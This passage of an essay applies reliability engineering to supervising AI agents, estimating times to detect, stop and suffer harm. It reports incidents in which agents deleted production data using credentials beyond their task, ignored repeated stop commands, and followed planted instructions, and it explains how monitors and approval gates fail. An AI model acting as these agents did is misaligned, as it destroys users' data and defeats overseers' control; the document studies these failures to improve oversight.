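Kenexis then divides the available time among the parts, usually allowing 10 seconds for the whole function: 1 for the sensor, 1 for the controller and 8 for the valve. Valves move about an inch per second, so a 30-inch valve needs an exception, and someone has to confirm that a total of 32 seconds is fast enough for the process. An agent's overseers could usefully divide their total between D and R in the same way, because the person on call can't tell from "under ten minutes" how quickly to answer the phone.

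A monitor that reads the log once a minute would usually be too late to stop a coding agent like the one that deleted a database in about nine seconds, even if it could halt the agent instantly. Engineers can work out a guaranteed worst-case response time for a sensor and a valve, but not for a person woken at 1:30 a.m., so a plan that relies on that person to stop a hazard this fast has no sound basis.

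### The agent's mistake as the hidden failure

Some of an agent's mistakes are hidden failures in the strict sense. Suppose an agent that manages backups leaves out the ledger. The company loses nothing unless the original is damaged. If this mistake happens once every 500 days and someone tries to restore the ledger from backup every 50 days, the backup is missing about 5% of the time.

A mismatched invoice is different because it will do harm without any second event. It is closer to a crack that is already visible and will grow until the part breaks. NAVAIR calls the time from the first detectable sign to the failure the *PF interval*, and sets the inspection interval $I$ by

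$$I = \frac{PF - T_C}{n},$$

where $T_C$ is the time needed to correct the problem and $n$ is the number of inspections that should fall within the window. More inspections are needed if each one is likely to miss the fault.

The mismatched invoice was visible in the log 89 hours 50 minutes before the accounts went to the lender, and it took 10 minutes to correct. Checking the log every 89 hours 40 minutes would leave just enough time to find and correct that entry. When the time available varies and safety is at stake, NAVAIR advises planning for the shortest. The agent works until 6 a.m., so an entry posted at the end of Thursday night's run leaves 11 hours before the accounts go out at 5 p.m. on Friday.

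By the formula, someone should then inspect the ledger every 10 hours 50 minutes, day and night. The accountant can inspect it less often because the agent posts only at night, so one review each morning covers all its work. A company can time its reviews this way because it knows when its agent runs and when its deadlines fall, whereas faults in metal can appear at any hour.

### Where the assumptions fail

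The simple formula holds only if failures arrive at a constant rate, but monitors probably break mostly when someone makes a change, such as to the model, the log format or permissions. Suppose the monitor is updated every 30 days, and each update has a 3% chance of breaking it. That is still an average of one failure per 1,000 days. The monitor is down 0.1% of the time if someone tests it the day after each update, and 2.9% of the time if they test it the day before the next one. The formula gives 1.5% for both schedules, because both have one test every 30 days. Testing soon after every change is therefore better than testing at fixed intervals regardless of when changes happen.

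The rate of the agent's own mistakes isn't constant either. A new model may make fewer mistakes or different ones, and one wrong supplier record can spoil every later invoice from that supplier. Four mistakes a year may all happen in one night. The expected number that occur while the monitor is dead remains 0.06, but they would tend to occur together, after many years in which the arrangement seemed to work.

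Dependence between the mistake and the monitor's failure causes a larger error in the calculation. Liu and colleagues leave out statistical dependence between components, as many maintenance models do. Nuclear engineers have long worried about it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item C-13* covers identical components that fail together under the same conditions, and sensors shared by the control and protection systems.

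An agent and its monitor can easily share a weakness. If a supplier changes its invoice layout, the agent may misread the new invoices while the monitor fails to read them at all. Suppose one serious mistake in ten has a cause that also disables the monitor. Of the four mistakes a year, 0.4 then go undetected for this reason, and the other 3.6 add 0.054 undetected mistakes, for a total of about 0.45 a year, more than seven times the original estimate. Testing the monitor every day instead of every month would barely reduce this, because the monitor fails just when the agent makes the mistake. A monitor that reads the bank's records instead of the agent's log, and uses a different model from the agent, would probably help more.

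Engineers can also usually count on the dangerous event to expose the dead device. If a building fills with smoke and no alarm sounds, people know that the detector is broken. Lienhardt and colleagues build this into their model. With constant failure rates and no tests at all, the long-run unavailability in the model is

$$\frac{\lambda_S}{\lambda_S + \lambda_D},$$

where $\lambda_S$ is the rate at which the device fails and $\lambda_D$ is the rate of events that require it. For the agent's monitor, this gives about 8%, because on average a serious mistake reveals the dead monitor after three months.

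But a wrong figure in a ledger is easier to overlook than smoke. If nobody notices the mistake, nobody learns that the monitor missed it, and the monitor stays broken. If nobody tests the monitor or discovers any mistakes, one that fails once in 1,000 days would be down for an average of 39% of its first three years, and the share would keep rising. A company also can't infer from a year without alerts that its monitor works, since a broken monitor wouldn't have produced any either.

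## How quickly an agent's mistake becomes damage

Engineers can calculate how long a reactor takes to overheat, but nobody publishes a time to harm (H) for an agent that pays invoices, so whoever deploys the agent has to estimate it. Knowing how the damage is likely to develop helps, because some mistakes do all their harm immediately and others do none for months.

### Four patterns of damage

*Immediate* damage is complete, or nearly so, as soon as the action takes effect, so checking an hour later prevents no more of it than checking a week later. Wang and colleagues describe a Google agent, Antigravity, that was trying to clear one project's cache but deleted the user's entire drive partition. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed.

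*Delayed* damage waits for an event with a known date, such as a payment run or a merge of new code into the version customers use. The line stays at zero until the event and then jumps. H is the time left until the event, so it depends on when the agent makes the mistake. If an agent prepares payments all week for a run at noon on Friday, a mistake at noon on Monday has an H of four days, and one at 11:50 on Friday has an H of ten minutes. The delay helps only if someone checks what is waiting. In one of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, an attacker used deceptive prompts to make a trading agent move funds, and nobody saw the queued instructions until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet.

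*Accumulating* damage builds up from many small errors, so the line climbs gradually. Suppose an agent updates 400 customer records a night, gets 1% of them wrong, and each wrong record takes 15 minutes to correct. One night's errors take an hour to fix, and a month's take 30 hours. The first wrong record hardly matters, so a more useful H is the time until the backlog exceeds what the company would bother to correct. If the limit is an eight-hour working day, H is eight nights. The limit is a judgement about how much correction work is worth doing, and another company might set it much higher.

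Errors can also accumulate within a single document. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 language models on editing real documents from 52 professional fields. Each model made a change, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by expense category, and then had to reverse it. A perfect model would end up with the original document. On average, the three strongest models had lost about 5% of the content after the first pair of edits, 18% after the fifth and 25% after the tenth, so the damage grew more slowly towards the end.

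Newer models have replaced those three since April 2026, and the losses are probably smaller now. Short trials also predicted long runs badly, and that finding may hold for longer. Two of the models scored 91.5 and 91.1 out of 100 after one pair of edits, but 48.3 and 64.1 after ten pairs. A company that measures its agent's errors for one night and multiplies by 30 could get a very inaccurate estimate for the month.

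*Dormant* damage begins when somebody relies on the result, and nobody knows when that will be. The consultancy Deloitte delivered a report costing A$440,000 to an Australian government department with fabricated references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication. If people rely on a wrong figure at random, about once every 30 days, the chance that it has done harm by day $t$ is

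$$1 - e^{-t/30}.$$

The average time to harm is 30 days, but there is a 10% chance that someone relies on the figure within about three days.

One mistake can follow several of these patterns in turn. Lovable's inverted login check did no harm before developers published the applications that contained it. After that, the flaw lay dormant until someone tried the login. One of the applications exposed 18,697 user records.

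### Why deleting a message doesn't help

Sending information to the wrong person does immediate damage, and deleting the message doesn't change what the recipient has learned or copied. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how well agents recognise risk, separates the technical question of whether the data can be restored from the practical question of whether the consequences can be undone. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a rollback can restore a code repository while a message the agent sent remains public.

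Strictly speaking, H lasts until the first outsider reads or copies the message. An email that goes out at 3 a.m. may sit unread until 8. But the sender usually can't tell whether anyone has opened it, and a program may copy it within a second of arrival, so it is safer to plan for an H of zero. A leaked password is a partial exception, because changing it before anyone has used it makes the leaked copy useless.

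Wang and colleagues describe a reconciliation agent at a financial firm that exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request worded like routine administration. The system logged the export only after the data had left, so D + R would have exceeded H even if someone had read the entry immediately.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar result with a formal model that splits harm into reversible and irreversible parts. In this model, review and undoing cannot replace prevention for the irreversible part, where prevention means removing the agent's ability to do the harm. This agrees with the inequality if review comes after the action, because D + R can't be less than zero. An approval gate still works, since the approver can refuse before the action happens.

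### Estimating H for a task

To estimate H for a task, list every action that the agent's permissions allow. For each action $a$, find the first effect that nobody could undo, and the shortest time $H_a$ in which it could happen. Then take the smallest:

$$H_{\text{task}} = \min_a H_a.$$

For the agent that reconciles invoices overnight, the list might look like this:

| What the permissions allow | First effect that nobody can undo | Shortest H |
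|---|---|---|
| Post a ledger entry | The lender receives wrong accounts on Friday at 17:00 | 11 hours |
| Pay a supplier at the account on file | The supplier spends the money and can't refund it | Weeks |
| Change a supplier's bank details, then pay | A thief moves the money out of reach | Minutes |
| Delete a scanned invoice | The recycle bin empties after 30 days | 30 days |
| Email any address | An outsider reads confidential prices | Near zero |

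With all of these permissions, H is near zero because of the email permission, which the agent doesn't need for matching invoices. Suppose the company removes that permission and puts an approval gate on changes to bank details, without changing the model or the task. The shortest remaining time to harm is then the 11 hours for a ledger entry made at the end of Thursday night's run. The accountant starts work at 8:30, so the morning review comes early enough.

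Taking the minimum is pessimistic because it ignores how likely each action is. An agent that emails strangers every night gets the same H as one that never has. Still, someone who leaves an action off the list because it seems unlikely is usually judging by the agent's task, which can be a poor guide to what the agent will do.

The second column can also be hard to fill in. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agent systems, including 46 research papers. How agents reach their tools was clear in 40 of them, but how to recover from a wrong action was clear in only 2. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so ordinary product documentation may well be less clear. The surest way to find out whether a deletion is reversible is to delete something unimportant and try to restore it.

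### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A Cursor coding agent took about nine seconds to delete a database belonging to PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, the agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate system for testing changes. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

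The task didn't require deleting anything, but the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it in a single request that deleted the volume holding the live data. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so the company lost access to them as well. This was a hidden failure, since the backups would have looked fine until somebody lost the volume.

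Crane blames Railway for giving every token full authority. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying that narrower tokens existed but the setup process made the broadest one the easiest to create. Whichever account is right, a list of permissions based on the staging task would have missed the deletion. The list has to include everything the agent could do with any credential it can find.

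It also has to include every route to the same action. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The same deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. (Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too.)

PocketOS got its data back. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both confirmed this, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site, and its staff restored the data on Sunday, about 30 minutes after the chief executive contacted Crane.

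The data came back, so the lasting damage was the disruption to the rental firms. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of who they were. Measured by that disruption, H was at most a night, and as little as a few minutes if a firm needed its bookings that same afternoon. D was short because Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. R was the longest delay. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. Restoring the data on Friday evening would have spared the firms most of Saturday's trouble.

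Before the event, though, PocketOS should still have planned with an H close to zero. A company can count only on a recovery that it knows about and can start, and nobody at PocketOS knew about the disaster backups.

### Instructions and permissions

In a September 2026 Reddit post that has since disappeared, a developer described an even larger deletion. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer had told the agent to copy some files, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). Ten restoration jobs had gone well, but the eleventh involved a test folder containing 614 links, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to other places on the disk. The agent's cleanup followed the links and deleted the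 live files. It also deleted the stored copies and history that Git, a version-control system, would have needed to restore them.

All of this comes from one person's account, and nobody seems to have reported whether the developer recovered the files. If the files disappeared at a steady rate, a person who stopped the agent after ten seconds would still have lost more than 4,000. The French report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* traces the deletion to a script the agent wrote. Because the mistake was already in the script before it ran, H may have been longer than the deletion took, and someone who read the script first could have prevented the loss.

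Both agents had instructions that should have ruled out these deletions. PocketOS's project rules told its agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Wang and colleagues conclude from similar cases that an agent treats a prohibition in its prompt as one request to weigh against others, not as a firm boundary. Instructions may well make an action less likely, but the agent can still take it as long as its permissions allow it.

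An agent can also get its permissions from a person. When Amazon assigned its Kiro agent to fix a bug, the agent inherited an engineer's elevated access. That access let it delete and recreate the environment without the two-person sign-off that such changes normally require. The deletion took an AWS cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

### A scale for reversibility

A shared list of which tools have reversible effects would save companies some of this work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose a five-class scale in *Can You Undo It?*, a November preprint. They don't attach times to the classes, but the last column of this table follows from their definitions.

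| Class | What recovery takes | What this implies for H |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside the agent changes | No limit |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Lasts until exact restoration stops being possible |
| R2, compensable | A compensating action with a known, limited cost | Lasts until compensation stops being possible, for example when a refund period ends |
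| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Uncertain, so plan for a short one |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Zero once the action takes effect |

Exact restoration requires that the earlier state was recorded in full, that whoever is responsible for the action can restore it without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. PocketOS needed help because only Railway could use the disaster backups. Disclosure always breaks the condition about outsiders, so Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4 even if the sender can delete the message.

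Requirements can lapse over time, and H ends when the first one does. The mismatched invoice meets all three until 17:00 on Friday, when the lender receives the accounts. If a file system keeps old versions for one day, H for a bad edit is at most a day. The suggested policy lets an agent take R1 actions on its own and notify someone afterwards, which is too permissive if the person reads the notice after the old version has been deleted.

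Restoring a file to undo an agent's edit can erase other people's later work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on four files, each edited by an agent and then by someone else. Restoring the copy saved before both edits erased the later edit in all four. Merging the versions kept the later edit if it was in a separate paragraph, but a person had to resolve edits to the same line. Even with a permanent backup, undoing an agent's work gets harder as other people build on it.

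Waghmare and Sufi applied the scale to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. They rated 333 tools R0 (changes nothing) and 115 R4 (irreversible), so 57% of the 203 tools that change anything are rated irreversible.

The labels are weak evidence. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI assistance, and only Sufi completed a review, mostly by approving AI-proposed ratings in batches. Of the 148 ratings from that review, 75 matched the original labels, 67 put the tool in a less reversible class, and 6 put it in a more reversible one. The ratings matched 58 of the 68 labels at the ends of the scale (R0 and R4), but only 17 of the 80 in the three middle classes. Only 1 of the 31 tools labelled restorable kept that label. Companies most need help with the middle classes, because H there is neither zero nor unlimited. For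 now, the three requirements are more useful than the labels.

Waghmare and Sufi also test the scale on 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where an approval gate would have paused the agent. In 949 of these runs, the agent met planted instructions meant to misdirect it. The attack succeeded in 47, and they could link 29 of those to a particular action. Their gate would have paused all 29 actions, while a rule of asking before every change would have paused 18.

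The other 11 actions were web requests, which count as reading. A web request can also send information out, so the gate treats it as irreversible once the agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web requests as ordinary reading, the gate also paused only 18 actions. An agent that can read customer records and open any web page can disclose those records, so anyone listing an agent's actions should consider them in combination.

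This protection would have required 1,904 approvals over 1,209 ordinary runs, or about 1.6 per run. That is only nine more than the simple rule would have required. But the test only counted the points where the gate would have required approval. Nobody reran the agents, so the test can't show whether an approver would have refused the harmful actions.

### Evidence from 695 incidents

Past incidents are another possible source for H, besides lists and labels. Wang and colleagues took two public repositories of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records on 17 June 2026. They searched for 98 agent products by name, for the repositories' own "agentic" tag, and for "agent" or "bot" in the titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each one against its news reports and excluded 255 because the system wasn't an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the harm didn't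 arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

That left 695 incidents. Wang and colleagues developed 12 types of failure from a random sample of 200, revising the definitions over more than sixteen rounds. One incident can count under several types. They coded the agent's autonomy as low if a person took part in each of its contributions, and high if the agent continued on its own between the points where a person was involved. Two of them coded 139 incidents independently and agreed well. Their Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the types of failure.

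In 152 incidents, nobody noticed the failure before it affected later actions or other people. Autonomy was low in 114 of these, and the failure typically went unnoticed because the finished text looked correct. Autonomy was high in 54 of the 60 incidents in which people saw the failure but couldn't stop it in time. This difference makes sense because a person who takes part in every step has a chance to object before anything happens.

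These incident counts can't show what share of autonomous agents' failures happen too fast to stop. The 54 incidents are 22% of the 242 high-autonomy ones, but, as Wang and colleagues warn, counts of publicly reported failures aren't rates, and nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. Journalists don't write about an accountant correcting a wrong entry the next morning, so the repositories probably contain far too few cases in which later review worked. The 152 failures counted as unnoticed were all noticed eventually, so that count, like dwell-time figures, leaves out whatever is still hidden.

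Wang and colleagues also checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 qualified. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 incidents in the two repositories. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also from recent years, so differences between high and low autonomy may partly be differences between newer and older systems.

Even a complete collection would not give a typical H, because neither repository records how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, or whether anyone could undo the outcome. A company that wants a figure for its own agent will have to work it out from the agent's permissions, the deadlines and its own attempts to restore things.

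## How quickly live supervision catches and stops a mistake

A person or program supervising an agent live doesn't have to wait until morning to find a mistake, but still needs time to notice and stop it. This delay has several parts, and researchers have measured only some of them.

### Six steps from a mistake to a stop

First, a sign of the mistake has to appear. The supervisor then has to look at it, understand it, decide to step in and send a stop, and the stop has to take effect. The first three steps make up the time to detect (D), and the other three make up most of the response time (R):

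$$D = t_{\text{sign}} + t_{\text{look}} + t_{\text{understand}}, \qquad R \approx t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{send}} + t_{\text{effect}}.$$

R does not include any repair work needed to contain the damage. The times in this table are plausible guesses, not measurements, and assume that a mistake shows on the screen immediately. They compare a supervisor who watches the screen with one who does other work and checks every ten minutes.

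| Step | Watching the screen | Checking every 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The sign appears | 0 s | 0 s |
| The supervisor looks | 2 s | 5 min on average |
| Understands | 10 s | 2 min |
| Decides | 5 s | 30 s |
| Sends a stop | 3 s | 10 s |
| The stop takes effect | 1 s | 1 s |
| Total | 21 s | 7 min 41 s |

Ten seconds is optimistic for understanding anything complicated. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people took between 390 and 525 seconds on average to judge whether a web-browsing agent had completed a task correctly, depending on how the display summarised the run. They were thinking aloud and judging a whole run, so one suspicious step should take less time. But logs can be long even for simple tasks. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one trivia question about where US presidents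 were born. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read.

In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) timed a coding agent and found a median of 1.53 seconds between actions. Nine in ten gaps were 2.33 seconds or shorter, and the longest, 15.87 seconds, came from a slow set of software tests. At the median pace, the agent takes about 14 more actions before the attentive supervisor stops it, and about 300 before the other supervisor does.

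Those figures come from only 65 gaps in five runs, with a small, fast model working on small projects. Modgil later noted in a correction that a commercial coding agent running larger models acted more slowly. Agents that work through a screen are probably slower too. In one example from *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), an agent needed 5.8 seconds to produce a click, so it would make only three or four clicks in 21 seconds.

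The number of actions matters less than what they do. The agent at PocketOS deleted the live data with a single request, so a supervisor who waited for a sign on the screen could not have prevented it. The forged invoice took 70 minutes to do lasting damage, so even someone who checked the screen every ten minutes could have stopped the payment if they recognised the forgery. Live supervision by a person is therefore most useful when the time to harm (H) is between a few minutes and a few hours. The person is usually too late when H is shorter, and somebody can check the work afterwards when it is longer.

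Many agents pause for human intervention before a supervisor would have caught up with them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Ten steps take about 15 seconds at Modgil's median pace and about a minute at 5.8 seconds per step.

### What people do while an agent works

In practice, the supervisor is often looking at something else. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched their agents live, and when they did, they skimmed. They noticed trouble mostly through indirect signs, such as a run taking unusually long.

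Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers had split their work into small tasks. The agents finished quickly, and checking the result was easier than following each step. Waiting to check the result is reasonable if nothing irreversible happens before then. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers. Agents also run for much longer now than they did in mid-2025, so small tasks may explain less of what people do today.

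Passi and Singh found something similar during fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society. A team in a computational biology laboratory was testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks. The team examined the agents' outputs and logs afterwards instead of watching them continuously. One researcher could quickly check whether an analysis of walking fruit flies made sense by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately, and if they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

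A plot like this cuts the time to understand a mistake from minutes to seconds, but only for mistakes that show up in it. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot would still look fine. A similar display for the invoice agent might list every supplier whose bank details changed that night, which would reveal the forged invoice but not the mismatched one.

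People who tried a browser agent in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* wanted to leave it running and do something else. At one point, the agent assumed its user lived outside Washington State, which affected the price of aquarium tickets. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent's software prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching then.

Anthropic has larger-scale data from Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, and experienced users do so in over 40%, according to a summary of the same study, *Measuring agent autonomy*. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Anthropic's text, which a blog reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

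People may be switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. But the tool asks for approval by default, so part of the change may come from users adjusting their settings. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. An interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes people missed, or how long they took to stop the ones they saw.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent before it makes a mistake. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes users who took over because the agent had failed at the same task before, especially when they feared an error that they couldn't undo. Taking over early means they don't have to catch the mistake in time, but they need to know in advance where the agent tends to fail.

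### Why watching gets worse with time

Supervisors find it hard to keep watching, even when they intend to. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on human attention, which has found that people detect fewer signals when the signals are rare and when they have been watching for a long time. If an agent works eight hours every night and makes four serious mistakes a year, its supervisor would watch for about 730 hours per mistake on average. Improving the agent would make mistakes rarer, so its supervisor would probably catch a smaller share of them.

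Seeing an agent fail may restore a person's attention only briefly. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people using a coding agent that sometimes made hidden mistakes. They caught 12 of 24 when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when it had completed a task correctly between the visible failure and the hidden mistake. The second result comes from just six people, so the true gap could be much smaller.

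Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors and training them to recognise their own fatigue. Rotation should help with long watches, but a fresh supervisor still has to look for something that almost never happens.

### Four minutes in an inbox

Summer Yue, the Meta director whose agent ignored her stop commands, was paying attention. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an agent she ran on a Mac mini at home and controlled by chat, to suggest which emails to archive or delete. Her approval gate was only a sentence in the chat telling it not to act until she said so. This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense the earlier conversation to make room, and it lost her instruction in the process.

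Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reproduced her account and described a screenshot of the messages. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what was going on. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop, and at 6:03 to stop again, this time in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands to clear out old mail. She then ran to the Mac mini, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says she had to terminate the agent there.

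She had recognised the problem by 6:01, so R was more than two minutes plus the time to reach the computer. If each deletion was permanent, as Wang and colleagues report, H was zero for every message, and R alone exceeded it. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) also mentions hundreds of deleted emails. But the commands in the screenshot use the word "trash", and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days. If that is where the messages went, H was 30 days, and after the late stop she only had to restore them.

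In either case, stopping the agent was the slow part. Her messages went to the agent, so they could work only if it read and obeyed them. This is a common problem. Wang and colleagues found 42 incidents in which a person was closely involved in the agent's work but couldn't regain control, and in 25 of them the agent carried on or escalated after the user objected. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had given up on redirecting an agent during a run and preferred to stop it and start again with a better prompt.

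A stop is more reliable if it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. The supervisor could end the process or revoke the agent's access to the mailbox, ideally from a phone. Supervisors should also practise the stop on a harmless run and time it, since the time it takes to stop the agent is much easier to measure than the time it takes a person to notice a mistake.

### Monitors that check every step

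A monitoring program doesn't get bored, and it can read a log faster than a person can. Some monitors look for particular dangerous actions, some check whether the latest action has caused harm, and some keep a running score of how badly a run is going.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents an incident-response system that checks each action after it happens. A developer writes rules in ordinary language, each with a trigger, a condition and a remedy. One rule, triggered whenever the agent runs Python code, checks whether a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected folder. If so, AIR instructs the agent to delete the copy and check that no others are exposed. AIR then ends the task and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

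They timed the check and the response on three kinds of agent, all using the model GPT-5:

| Agent | Check | Response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 6.9 s | 10.5 s | 17.4 s |
| Handles objects in simulated rooms | 8.6 s | 22.2 s | 30.8 s |
| Uses a web browser | 11.7 s | 25.9 s | 37.6 s |

Only the coding agent's total is below the 21 seconds assumed for an attentive person. But AIR has the advantage that the agent does its own checking between steps, so it can't continue the task during a check. Damage can still spread outside the agent during those seconds, and the action under review has already happened. Xiao and colleagues accept that AIR can't restore a deleted file or recall a published one. For such cases, they measured only whether it could prevent a repeat.

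AIR detected more than 90% of incidents, although Xiao and colleagues had written its rules for the same categories of risk that they tested. With rules written by a language model, detection ranged from 85% to 96%. The checks also slowed safe tasks, which took about 1.4 times as long. Xiao and colleagues suggest running a smaller, faster model alongside the agent, with a short pause before each new step.

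A monitor that is faster than the agent can also stop an action before it takes effect. The program in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* watches the screen while the agent is thinking. In a colour-matching game, the colours moved during the 5.8 seconds the agent needed to produce a click. The program detected the change and discarded the click, which would have landed on the wrong colour.

### Fast alarms and false alarms

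AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks. That is encouraging, but a true false-alarm rate of 3.5% would still produce no alarms in 85 tasks about one time in twenty. At that rate, an agent that does 200 tasks a night would wake someone with a false alarm about seven times a night.

Monitors that keep a running score make the trade-off between speed and false alarms easy to see. A standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. In the version that Modgil tested, each action $i$ counts as $e_i = 1$ if it produced an error and 0 if it didn't, and the score is

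$$g_i = \max(0,\; g_{i-1} + e_i - 0.10).$$

The alarm sounds when $g$ reaches 1.0. An error adds 0.9, and each action without one takes away 0.1, so the score falls back to zero if errors are rare. Here is a short series:

| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error $e$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score $g$ | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The first error alone doesn't set off the alarm, but the second follows soon enough to trigger it at action 5. If nine error-free actions had separated the two, the score would have returned to zero and the second error wouldn't have triggered the alarm.

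Suppose 5% of an agent's actions produce harmless errors at random, such as a mistyped command that the agent corrects at once. If the score restarts at zero after each alarm, this monitor gives a false alarm about every 74 actions, or roughly every two minutes at Modgil's median pace. Raising the threshold to 2.0 reduces this to one in about 304 actions, but it also delays the detection of real faults. If a fault makes every third action fail, the alarm comes on the seventh action instead of the fourth, less than five seconds later. That delay seems worthwhile for a fault whose damage builds up gradually. Neither setting would catch the forged payment, because every action in it succeeded.

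Modgil also tested a score that fades with time instead of with each action. It rose when the agent ran into trouble and lost half its excess every 150 seconds. When Modgil replayed 20 recorded runs with one second between actions, the score rose above the alarm threshold in all of them and stayed above it. With 60 seconds between actions, it crossed the threshold in only one. So the same monitor can sound constantly for a fast agent and almost never for a slow one. CUSUM gave identical alarms at every speed because it counts actions, not seconds. But none of the alarms Modgil tested matched the moments when human reviewers thought someone should step in.

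Even a correct alarm can be unnecessary, because agents often fix their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs of agents using computers and websites. The agents corrected 54.8% of their errors on computer tasks and 32.8% on web tasks without help. Half of these recoveries took no more than two steps on computer tasks and three on web tasks, so a person who needs 21 seconds to intervene would often arrive after the agent had fixed the problem. Newer models may recover more often, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6%.

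Duan and colleagues conclude that supervisors should leave an agent alone when it is likely to recover, and they built a program to predict this. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the program identified 64% of the errors that the agent would not fix, so a supervisor relying on it would have waited through the other 36%. They also define recovery narrowly, by whether the error still obstructs the task. If an agent emails a price list to the wrong customer and then sends it to the right one, the error no longer obstructs the task, but the wrong customer still has the prices. Waiting makes sense only for errors whose H is longer than the time the agent needs to recover.

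### Approval gates trade speed for judgement

An action waits at an approval gate, so the approver doesn't have to be fast. The gate's effectiveness depends on the catch probability $q$, the chance that the approver recognises a mistaken action. A share $1 - q$ of mistaken actions gets through, however long the agent waits.

Approvers often can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files; some reports involved both. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

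Approvers also seem to become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the tenth of reviews done with the least experience to 42.4% in the tenth done with the most, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Better code could also explain this trend, but software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when short of time.

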